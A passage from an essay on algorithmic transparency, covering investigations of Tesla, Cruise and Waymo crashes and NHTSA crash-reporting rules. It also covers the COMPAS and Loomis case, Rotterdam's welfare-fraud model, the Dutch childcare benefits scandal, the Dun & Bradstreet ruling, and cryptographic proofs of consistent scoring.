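Pedal data can still settle some disputes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a car hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Tesla's Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Tesla in Key Largo

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so a human has to supervise it at all times. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked away from the road to pick up a dropped phone. The car ran past the end of the road and into a parked truck. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

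The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on a "collision snapshot", a batch of data showing what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, trace what happened to it. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla software engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted Tesla's copy later. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted.

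For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs searched a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer and found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received them. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering them.

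The snapshot helped both sides. It recorded that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away but still planned a path through the truck. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching.

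In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict a great deal.

Tesla has asked the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness, as Curley (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The appeal is pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has filed a brief supporting Tesla. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ.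 Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

For five and a half years, the plaintiffs couldn't see what the car had detected because the data was missing. The missing data can't have caused the crash, and one of the plaintiffs' main complaints, that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, didn't depend on the snapshot. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had publicly recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

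The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

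The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to examine the car's data, found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and so tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was. The software also failed to detect the person under the car. As in Tempe, engineers with access to the records could explain the failure fairly precisely.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and did not mention the dragging, although they already knew about it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published in January 2024, the staff had planned to rely on the video to show it, but internet problems seem to have kept some regulators from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone.

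California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had also omitted from a written crash report to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

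Cruise could have told regulators about the dragging in one sentence, without giving them access to the model. The delay mattered because other Cruise cars, programmed to pull over in the same way, kept driving in the city for three weeks.

### Waymo and the Austin school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for one. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

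In this case the remote agent's answer was wrong, and the car had been right to be cautious. The preliminary account doesn't explain what the agent could see or why they gave that answer. But the children's safety depended on a single remote answer, and nothing at the scene could correct it.

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months when NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed only that incident and none reported by Waymo. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

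On 24 November, in an NHTSA email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo about 19 school bus incidents that Austin's school district had documented, and whether it would stop driving while children were travelling, as the district had requested. Waymo refused and said that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week more safely than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

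The school district had evidence of the violations because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see a violation. Koopman also asks whether Waymo had missed an old fault or introduced a new one. If the fault was new, the millions of miles that earlier versions had driven did not show how the current version would behave around school buses.

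Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. The January incident happened after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

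The violations did not necessarily become more frequent after the software update, because the period after it was much longer than the part of the school year before it, and Waymo's fleet was growing. If the fix had halved the monthly number of violations, three months before it and six months after it would have produced equal totals. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not made its total public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Still, the fix was supposed to prevent these violations, and it did not prevent all of them.

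The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the case as ongoing in April 2026, and no final findings seem to have appeared by early December. When the board opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months.

### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report a crash involving an automated driving system even if it only damaged property, provided the damage is serious enough. They must report a driver-assistance crash only if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

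From 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several crash-reporting requirements. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one (Mayer Brown, 2025). They report less serious crashes monthly, and usually only one company has to report each crash.

The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). But NHTSA learned from the press about the school bus violations, which exposed many more children to danger than the crash did. A regulator that receives only crash reports will learn about some faults only after they injure someone.

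The reports also depend on what each company can detect. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, driverless cars generally record a lot of data, but many cars with driver assistance belong to private owners and send little or none back. The manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A company whose cars send back more data can therefore appear to have more crashes than a company whose cars send little.

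Late reports are another problem. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). According to NHTSA, Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Tesla's redactions

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public three of the most useful parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. The software version can help show whether an update fixed a fault. The second part is relevant to the complaint in the Key Largo case, and the written account usually explains who hit whom.

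Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had redacted the written account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla also accounts for about 85% of all such reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but that share is weak evidence about safety, because its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than other carmakers' customers and its cars send back more data. Lambert, the editor of the electric-car site Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to local news stories by time and place to learn what happened.

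NHTSA receives the unredacted reports and can still find defects from them. Researchers, reporters and victims' families see only the redacted versions, so they can't check whether the agency has missed a defect.

Tesla redacted the accounts of its robotaxi crashes too, and was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every one. It argued that publication would cause it financial harm. In May 2026 it released all 17, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises. They fall into these groups:

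| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The software hit a stationary object, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck | 5 |
| A remote driver hit a fence or a barricade | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car | 1 |
| A punctured tyre touched a curb | 1 |

Electrek concludes that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. That seems right, though another road user ran into the Tesla in slightly fewer than half of the crashes. The release made Tesla look better than the crash count alone had, so secrecy had probably hurt its reputation.

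The release also revealed two crashes under remote control, which nobody could have learned about by studying the driving software. In both July 2025 and January 2026, a remote employee took over a car that was stuck or needed directions and drove it into an obstacle at 8 or 9 miles per hour. A third remote driver hit a tree stump in Houston in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

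Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would hardly include the interventions that went well. To judge how dangerous remote driving is, an outsider would need to know how often Tesla's employees do it, which Tesla doesn't publish. Waymo says its remote staff advise the car but don't drive it. That removes the risk of clumsy remote steering, but the Austin agent's "No" was only advice and still sent a car past a school bus.

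Companies write the accounts in their own crash reports, and these accounts can contain mistakes. In one June 2026 report, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but another field in the same report listed the Tesla as backing up.

### Crash rates without mileage

A crash count has to be divided by the distance driven to measure safety, but the General Order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 1 million. The second company's crash rate is ten times the first's, but NHTSA's data would show only that it had fewer crashes.

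Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or about once every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Because 14 crashes is a small sample, the true figure for the robotaxis could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash. If the mileage estimate is sound, even the top of that range is far below the average driver's figure.

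The two figures may not count the same things. The robotaxi reports include a tyre touching a curb at 2 miles per hour, which few human drivers would report. They also include crashes in which another car ran into the back of a stopped Tesla. Counting only the five crashes in which the software drove into a stationary object would give roughly one per 160,000 miles, but the human figure would have to be limited in the same way for a fair comparison. Every robotaxi also had a safety monitor on board, who may have prevented other crashes.

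Waymo publishes its mileage, which allows much better comparisons. Its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries. The last figure is the least certain because serious injuries are rare.

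A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re looked at liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers. Liability claims mostly concern crashes the insured driver may have to pay for, so this comparison largely avoids counting crashes in which somebody else hits a stopped car.

The studies use different kinds of data and agree that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, which makes the finding fairly convincing. Their main weaknesses are that Waymo employees took part in all of them and that outsiders can't measure the mileage themselves. Outsiders can, however, compare Waymo's list of crashes with the reports in NHTSA's data.

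Crash rates leave out violations that don't end in a crash. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo says it does better than they do. Both claims depend on how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus. Bus cameras can count the violations, but only Waymo knows how many buses its cars have passed or stopped for. Waymo's good record in injury crashes doesn't settle the question, because a car can be safer overall and still handle one rare situation badly.

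### End-to-end driving software

Uber's software used separate stages to label objects, predict their movement, and plan the car's route. Each stage passed its results to the next in a form that engineers could read, so the logs contained entries such as "bicycle" and "standing still".

*End-to-end* software replaces some or all of these stages with a single neural network that turns sensor data into steering and braking. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software toward this design with a version released widely in 2024. The network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the camera images and the steering command, but no single number necessarily represents "bicycle". An investigator would learn about as little from a log of those numbers as from the weights of the lender's neural network.

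If an end-to-end car had hit the woman in Tempe, investigators could still have learned when it braked and what its cameras recorded, but they might not have been able to tell whether the network had failed to detect her, misclassified her or predicted that she would stop. In the Key Largo snapshot, the car's detection of a pedestrian and its planned path through the truck were separate entries, so anybody could see that they conflicted. An end-to-end system might not produce those entries. Some systems have extra outputs that draw the objects around the car on a screen, but these have the same weakness as other post-hoc explanations, because the part that steers may not use them.

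Investigators would have to rely more on experiments. They could replay the recorded images to the same network, remove the bicycle from the scene or move the woman to a crosswalk, and see whether the network brakes. These experiments require the full sensor recordings and the exact version of the network that was driving. An event data recorder stores neither, so the developer would have to keep both. Preserving and releasing this material matters even more for this kind of software than it did in Tempe.

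Repairs to end-to-end systems are also harder to check. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and an engineer could confirm the change by reading the code. The developer of an end-to-end system would typically retrain it with more examples and test whether its behaviour improved, but might not know whether the improvement covers unusual cases.

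Koopman says he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules. A stop sign on a bus, for instance, means something different from a stop sign on a post. He doesn't claim that this caused Waymo's violations, and nobody outside the company has shown that it did.

End-to-end software might have been safer in the Tempe case. Uber's engineers had designed readable software that did not account for jaywalkers. A network trained on ordinary city driving would have had many examples of people crossing in the middle of the road, and might have braked for this pedestrian. However, such a network is more opaque, so its failures would have been harder to explain.

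### Causes and delays

Nothing in the evidence from these cases suggests that people overlooked a fault because a neural network was too complex to understand. Uber's fault was in rules that its engineers had written. Exponent could explain Cruise's fault from the car's data, and the worst mistake in the January school bus incident was an answer that a person gave. In Key Largo, the driver wasn't watching and Tesla let him use Autopilot on that road. The cause of Waymo's other violations is unknown, so complexity may have played a part in them.

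There is a stronger case that secrecy contributed to the crashes, especially in Tempe, where an outside reviewer might have noticed that the system made no allowance for jaywalkers. No such review took place, so this is a guess. In the other cases, people mostly withheld or failed to find information about a crash that had already occurred. Regulators took days or weeks to learn the truth about the Cruise crash, and the Key Largo plaintiffs took more than five years to learn the truth about theirs.

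Such delays can lead to further failures because the cars in a fleet share the same software faults. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus affects the children at one stop, while a software fault can do the same at every stop the fleet visits until someone finds and fixes it. This is the best reason for reporting incidents promptly, and for reporting serious traffic violations as well as crashes. These cases provide only limited evidence about complexity, since most involve older software built in separate stages, with records that people could read.

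## Cases in which outsiders were shown the algorithm

Crash investigators can demand a company's records, but a defendant, a benefits claimant or a journalist usually has to ask for them and may get nothing. A few well-documented cases from courts and welfare offices make it possible to compare what people learned with different amounts of access.

### COMPAS: scores without a formula

COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 to 10 on each of three risks: reoffending before trial, committing any new crime, and committing a violent crime. It bases these ratings on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret.

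Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. In the report prepared for his sentencing, he scored high on all three COMPAS scales. The report also included a warning that the scores are not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited them as one reason for refusing probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

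Loomis argued that he couldn't show the scores were wrong without knowing how COMPAS had calculated them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his number of earlier arrests (12), and could argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. But the court ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any report that includes a score must also carry a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

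Loomis could confirm answers such as the 12 arrests, but he couldn't check how much they counted toward his score or whether the software had added everything up correctly. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The warnings do little about this, because a judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know how far to discount the score.

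In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court also passed up a chance to learn more about COMPAS by refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe, and Justice Abrahamson objected to the refusal in a concurrence. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer has said he didn't design it for sentencing. Still, the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the case doesn't show that secrecy harmed Loomis.

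Outsiders learned more by examining many scores together. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica (2016) compared the COMPAS scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In each group, it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the tool flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, the tool flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is about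 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend.

Knowing the formula would not have settled which kind of equality matters more. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* criticizes ProPublica's statistics, and *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) describes ProPublica's findings as not validated. That description is too strong for the gap in false alarms. Anyone can reproduce the gap from the data and code ProPublica published, and the disagreement is about what it means.

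The formula mattered for another of ProPublica's claims, that black defendants got higher scores even after it adjusted for age, sex and criminal record. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tested an assumption behind that claim. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum in which each year of age counts the same. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would fall on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted these scores and found that they followed a curve. On the general score, the lowest score fell by about 0.56 points between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 55 and 65.

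ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship between age and COMPAS scores. If one group of defendants is younger than the other, an analysis that models age incorrectly can attribute part of its effect to race. After subtracting a nonlinear effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, though this does not rule out that it did. They fitted each curve to data from 100 people or fewer, had none of the interview answers about work, education or drugs, and could not verify their assumptions without Northpointe.

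Northpointe's reply seemed to confirm the main point. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company called the formula in its guide an informal description. The company also told Rudin and her colleagues that COMPAS counts arrests, while they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link between the score and a person's record became somewhat clearer. Secrecy had therefore misled both ProPublica and, on a different point, its critics.

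Mistakes in individual scores are a more practical problem. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal records and low scores, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a clerk's typing error, a software failure or the formula itself. Northpointe says every agency using COMPAS can see all the variables and scoring, but that doesn't help a defendant who can't see them.

For comparison, Rudin and colleagues print a rule that predicts a new arrest for:

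- men aged 19 or 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

They say that rules about this simple predict reoffending as well as complex models, including on the Broward data. They offer this one as a model that people can see well enough to criticise, and don't recommend using it. If Loomis's 12 arrests count as earlier offences, the rule would have rated him a risk too, but he would have known exactly why. He could also have pointed to the line that treats young men more harshly than young women. He complained that COMPAS took his sex into account, but he couldn't say how much difference it made.

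### Are trade secrets a good enough reason?

*Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that courts should require an algorithm's owner to justify a claim of secrecy, because outsiders can't tell why the owner wants it. A company or agency that makes decisions on the public's behalf may prefer secrecy because it protects an invention or because it hides a cheap or biased design.

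Trade secrecy encourages companies to invest by stopping competitors from copying their work. When a government commissions a scoring tool, though, the contract already pays for the development, so the developer doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a product sold off the shelf to many agencies, such as COMPAS. But an ordinary product's secrets last only a limited time because competitors can usually take it apart, which they can't do with a scoring tool whose results are scattered among thousands of separate decisions. Buyers may also be unable to judge the tool's quality even after using it, so secrecy can reward a bad product as easily as a good one.

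Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property encourages research, but they think recidivism scores don't need it because academics already build models that are just as accurate. This is convincing for a short rule based on age and past offences, but less so for driving software that costs billions to develop. A patent also protects an invention, and it requires the inventor to publish it. By 2020 Northpointe was trying to patent its model.

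### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists had much better access in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture had built the first version. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, requested the files under freedom-of-information law and published an investigation with the magazine *WIRED* in March 2023. The reporters had the model, its list of 315 inputs and its training data, which covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated.

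The model's inputs included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports, and a caseworker's opinion of how well they could influence others. A resident could object to any of these without knowing how the model used them.

The model combined 500 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow by reading, but the reporters could run it. They made up welfare recipients, changed one characteristic at a time and checked how the score changed. It rose for women, for parents and for people who spoke little Dutch.

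An audit based only on outputs could not have done this. Welfare recipients didn't know their scores, so auditors could not have collected the scores from them. Even with a full list of scores, as in Broward County, an auditor might have seen that people with poor Dutch scored higher without knowing whether the cause was their language or something that often goes with it, such as their age or work history. Rudin and colleagues ran into this problem with COMPAS. The reporters in Rotterdam could change one input while holding the other 314 fixed. This is technically still only black-box access, but outsiders could not test the model this way until the city handed it over.

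The training data, which came from past investigations, showed whose cases the model had learned from. If inspectors had looked harder at one group, they would have found more violations there, and the model would have learned to suspect that group. Nobody could discover this by running the model. But the data couldn't provide a fair error rate, because the model had been trained on them.

The disclosure also came too late to protect anyone from this model. Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021, after the city's own audit office warned that it could produce biased results. That warning came two years before the public saw the details.

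### Gaming the system

Agencies often refuse to describe a fraud model because cheats might learn to evade it. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a real danger only if the model relies on features that are imperfect stand-ins for what the agency wants to know, people can change those features, the change is worth making, and it improves a person's result without making them more deserving.

Most of Rotterdam's troubling inputs fail this test. People can't change their age, and someone who learns Dutch to lower a fraud score has done something the city presumably wants. But a person could falsely claim to play sports, or give a false answer when a COMPAS interviewer asks how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. An agency could publish the weight it gives to past arrests and withhold the weight it gives to that question. It might also consider whether to score an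 answer that is so easy to fake.

New York City cites trade secrets and the risk of gaming as reasons for not telling parents the details of its school-admissions lottery. The result depends on priority rules and random numbers. Parents might be able to exploit a priority rule, but knowing a random number they can't change wouldn't help them cheat.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret model is sometimes the best available, when it is fairly accurate, easy to game and too expensive to replace. They suggest comparing an agency's worry about gaming with its record. Gaming produces undeserved approvals, so an agency's claim that it needs secrecy to prevent more of them is suspect if it already tolerates many.

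### The privacy of other people

Rotterdam's training data were useful to the reporters because they described real people on welfare, with up to 315 details about each. Even with the names removed, a neighbour might recognise someone from a few of those details, which is a good reason not to publish the file online.

Privacy isn't a good reason to withhold everything. The tests with invented people used no real person's records. A city can publish its list of inputs, the number of people from each group in the training data and the model's error rates for each group, as long as the groups are not very small. Someone who wants to check the records, for example to see whether past inspectors treated similar cases differently, needs the full data, but could work in the city's offices under a duty of confidentiality.

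### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often ordering them to repay several years of benefits. Families went bankrupt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. From 2013 the authority had used a self-learning model to select applications for officials to check.

The public learned in July 2020 that this model had treated whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which had started investigating after press reports, announced this and found it discriminatory. The tax authority had stopped using that input in October 2018, almost two years before anyone outside could object to it.

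Parents, a lawyer, the national ombudsman and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had exposed the wider scandal using letters, case files and the parents' accounts, without seeing the model. The parents couldn't have learned from these that nationality was an input, because even officials who received a flagged application couldn't see why the model had chosen it. The regulator was able to find out because European data-protection law entitles it to all the information it needs for its work. A list of inputs was enough to raise the question of nationality, so the regulator didn't need to follow the model's calculations.

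It's hard to say how much harm an earlier look at that list would have prevented. The model selected people for checks, but officials made the accusations, and the authority's strict reading of the law turned small mistakes into huge debts. Officials also used nationality in searches they ran without the model. Removing one input would not have changed most of this, though it might have spared some of the families the model selected.

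### Models too complex to disclose

Another objection is that disclosing a complicated model provides no useful information. *Beyond the "Black Box"* (Tschider, 2021) calls such models "dynamically inscrutable". Their creators can't easily explain them, and a model that keeps learning may have changed before anyone finishes explaining it. In Tschider's view, this complexity makes the models natural trade secrets, and limits on AI patents give companies more reason to keep them secret.

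Tschider still proposes that companies allow black-box testing and deposit information for others to review about the data they chose, the goals they set and how they trained and tested the system. She argues that much of what makes a system safe or fair lies in these choices. Cofone and Strandburg recommend nearly the same. They would have developers disclose the outcome a model predicts, its inputs, the sources of its training data and above all its *error profile*, meaning how often it wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people in each group. They also note that the complexity objection weakens the gaming objection, because people can't exploit a model that nobody understands.

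An error profile is a good place to start because it reveals neither the formula nor a way to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg would leave the calculation to the developer, who knows the system best, though they admit that such figures may not measure what society cares about. Epic's first sepsis model shows the risk of relying on a developer's figures, since the company's own looked far better than those from outside hospitals. An error profile is therefore much more useful if someone independent can check the data behind it.

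### Reasons that didn't match the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) illustrates why explanations need checking. Dun & Bradstreet told a customer who had been refused a phone contract that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month, so the explanation she received apparently described a different calculation.

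The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", including why the two results differed. A company must provide this even if the calculation is complex. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people this information if it would reveal a trade secret. A country can't settle the matter in advance, because someone has to weigh the customer's interests against the company's in each case.

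The ruling gives a person in her position more than Loomis got. Wisconsin's court let the algorithm stay secret and warned judges about the secrecy, while the European court requires the company to show the secret material to an official who can test the company's claim. But the European right covers only fully automated decisions. A decision by a judge who treats a score as one factor among several, as Loomis's judge did, might well fall outside it.

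### Showing the files to someone else

The European ruling requires the same restricted disclosure for other people's data as for trade secrets. An official could therefore check the calculation against the list of other customers' scores that the Austrian court's expert wanted, without showing the customer the list.

American courts have similar tools. A judge can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see a document, or can read the document in private. Under a protective order, an expert for Loomis could have recalculated his score and reported only whether it was right. Outside the courts, a company or agency can hire an auditor who publishes conclusions but not the code.

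The weak point is the intermediary who examines the algorithm. An auditor may depend on the company for future work, and a judge may not understand the code. Cofone and Strandburg suggest choosing reviewers according to whose conduct is in question, so that a government agency might examine a company but should not be the only check on another part of government. The reviewer also has to know what to ask for, as the dispute over Tesla's missing data from the Key Largo crash showed.

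Even a reviewer with clear authority can fail to obtain an explanation. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly to a customer. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more. When the customer asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council refused because it considered the company's explanation good enough. She had to go to court again, and the EU's Court of Justice answered more than five years after the first ruling.

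### Proof without publication

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed that agencies use cryptography to prove they had followed their own rules without publishing them. This could reduce reliance on outsiders who inspect the algorithm.

The first step is a *commitment*. Before the lender scores anyone, it publishes a code calculated from its formula and some random numbers. Nobody can work backward from the code to the formula, and the lender can't later substitute another formula that fits the same code. The second step is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about the committed formula is true without revealing anything else about it.

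For the lender's three-input formula, a method that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 does the job. It uses two public numbers, g and h, in a kind of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible. The lender seals each weight w with its own random number r:

C = g^w × h^r

It publishes one code for the starting score of 300 (C₀) and one each for the weights 4, 10 and −60 (C₁, C₂ and C₃). The applicant from the first example earns 40,000 euros, has spent three years in the job and has missed one payment. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so anyone can combine the codes:

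C₀ × C₁^40 × C₂^3 × C₃ = g^(300 + 160 + 30 − 60) × h^R = g^430 × h^R

R is the matching sum of the lender's random numbers. The lender gives the applicant R and the score, 430. The applicant calculates g^430 × h^R and compares the result with the combined codes. If they match, the sealed weights produced the score, and the applicant still doesn't know any of the weights.

| What the applicant may want to know | What the match shows |
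|---|---|
| Did the declared formula produce this score? | Yes |
| Did the lender use the same formula for a neighbour? | Yes, if the neighbour's score also matches the same codes |
| Did the applicant really miss a payment? | Nothing, because the proof takes the data as given |
| Is a 60-point penalty fair, or any use in predicting default? | Nothing |
| Did the lender base its decision on the score? | Nothing |

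The proof is useful because it shows that the lender was consistent, but it does not show that the model is sound. A formula that took 500 points off everyone from one neighbourhood would also pass.

A proof also wouldn't keep a model this simple secret for long. The formula has four unknown numbers, so four applicants with suitably different data could compare their scores and solve for all of them.

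The Austrian customer couldn't check whether Dun & Bradstreet had scored her consistently. If the company had published a single commitment and attached a proof to every score, the good score it sent her and the bad one behind the refusal could not both have passed verification if they were based on the same data. Kroll and colleagues also applied the idea to lotteries. New York could commit to its random numbers before parents apply, and each family could later confirm that officials hadn't changed their child's number.

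The lender's neural network is much harder to handle because the function f, which turns negative numbers into zero, can't be calculated by multiplying codes together. The lender would need a more elaborate proof that covers every step. Such proofs have become much faster. zkGPT, a system published in 2025, can prove a calculation by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. That would be fast enough for a loan or a benefits claim, but far too slow for a car that has to brake. Today's leading language models are also far larger than GPT-2.

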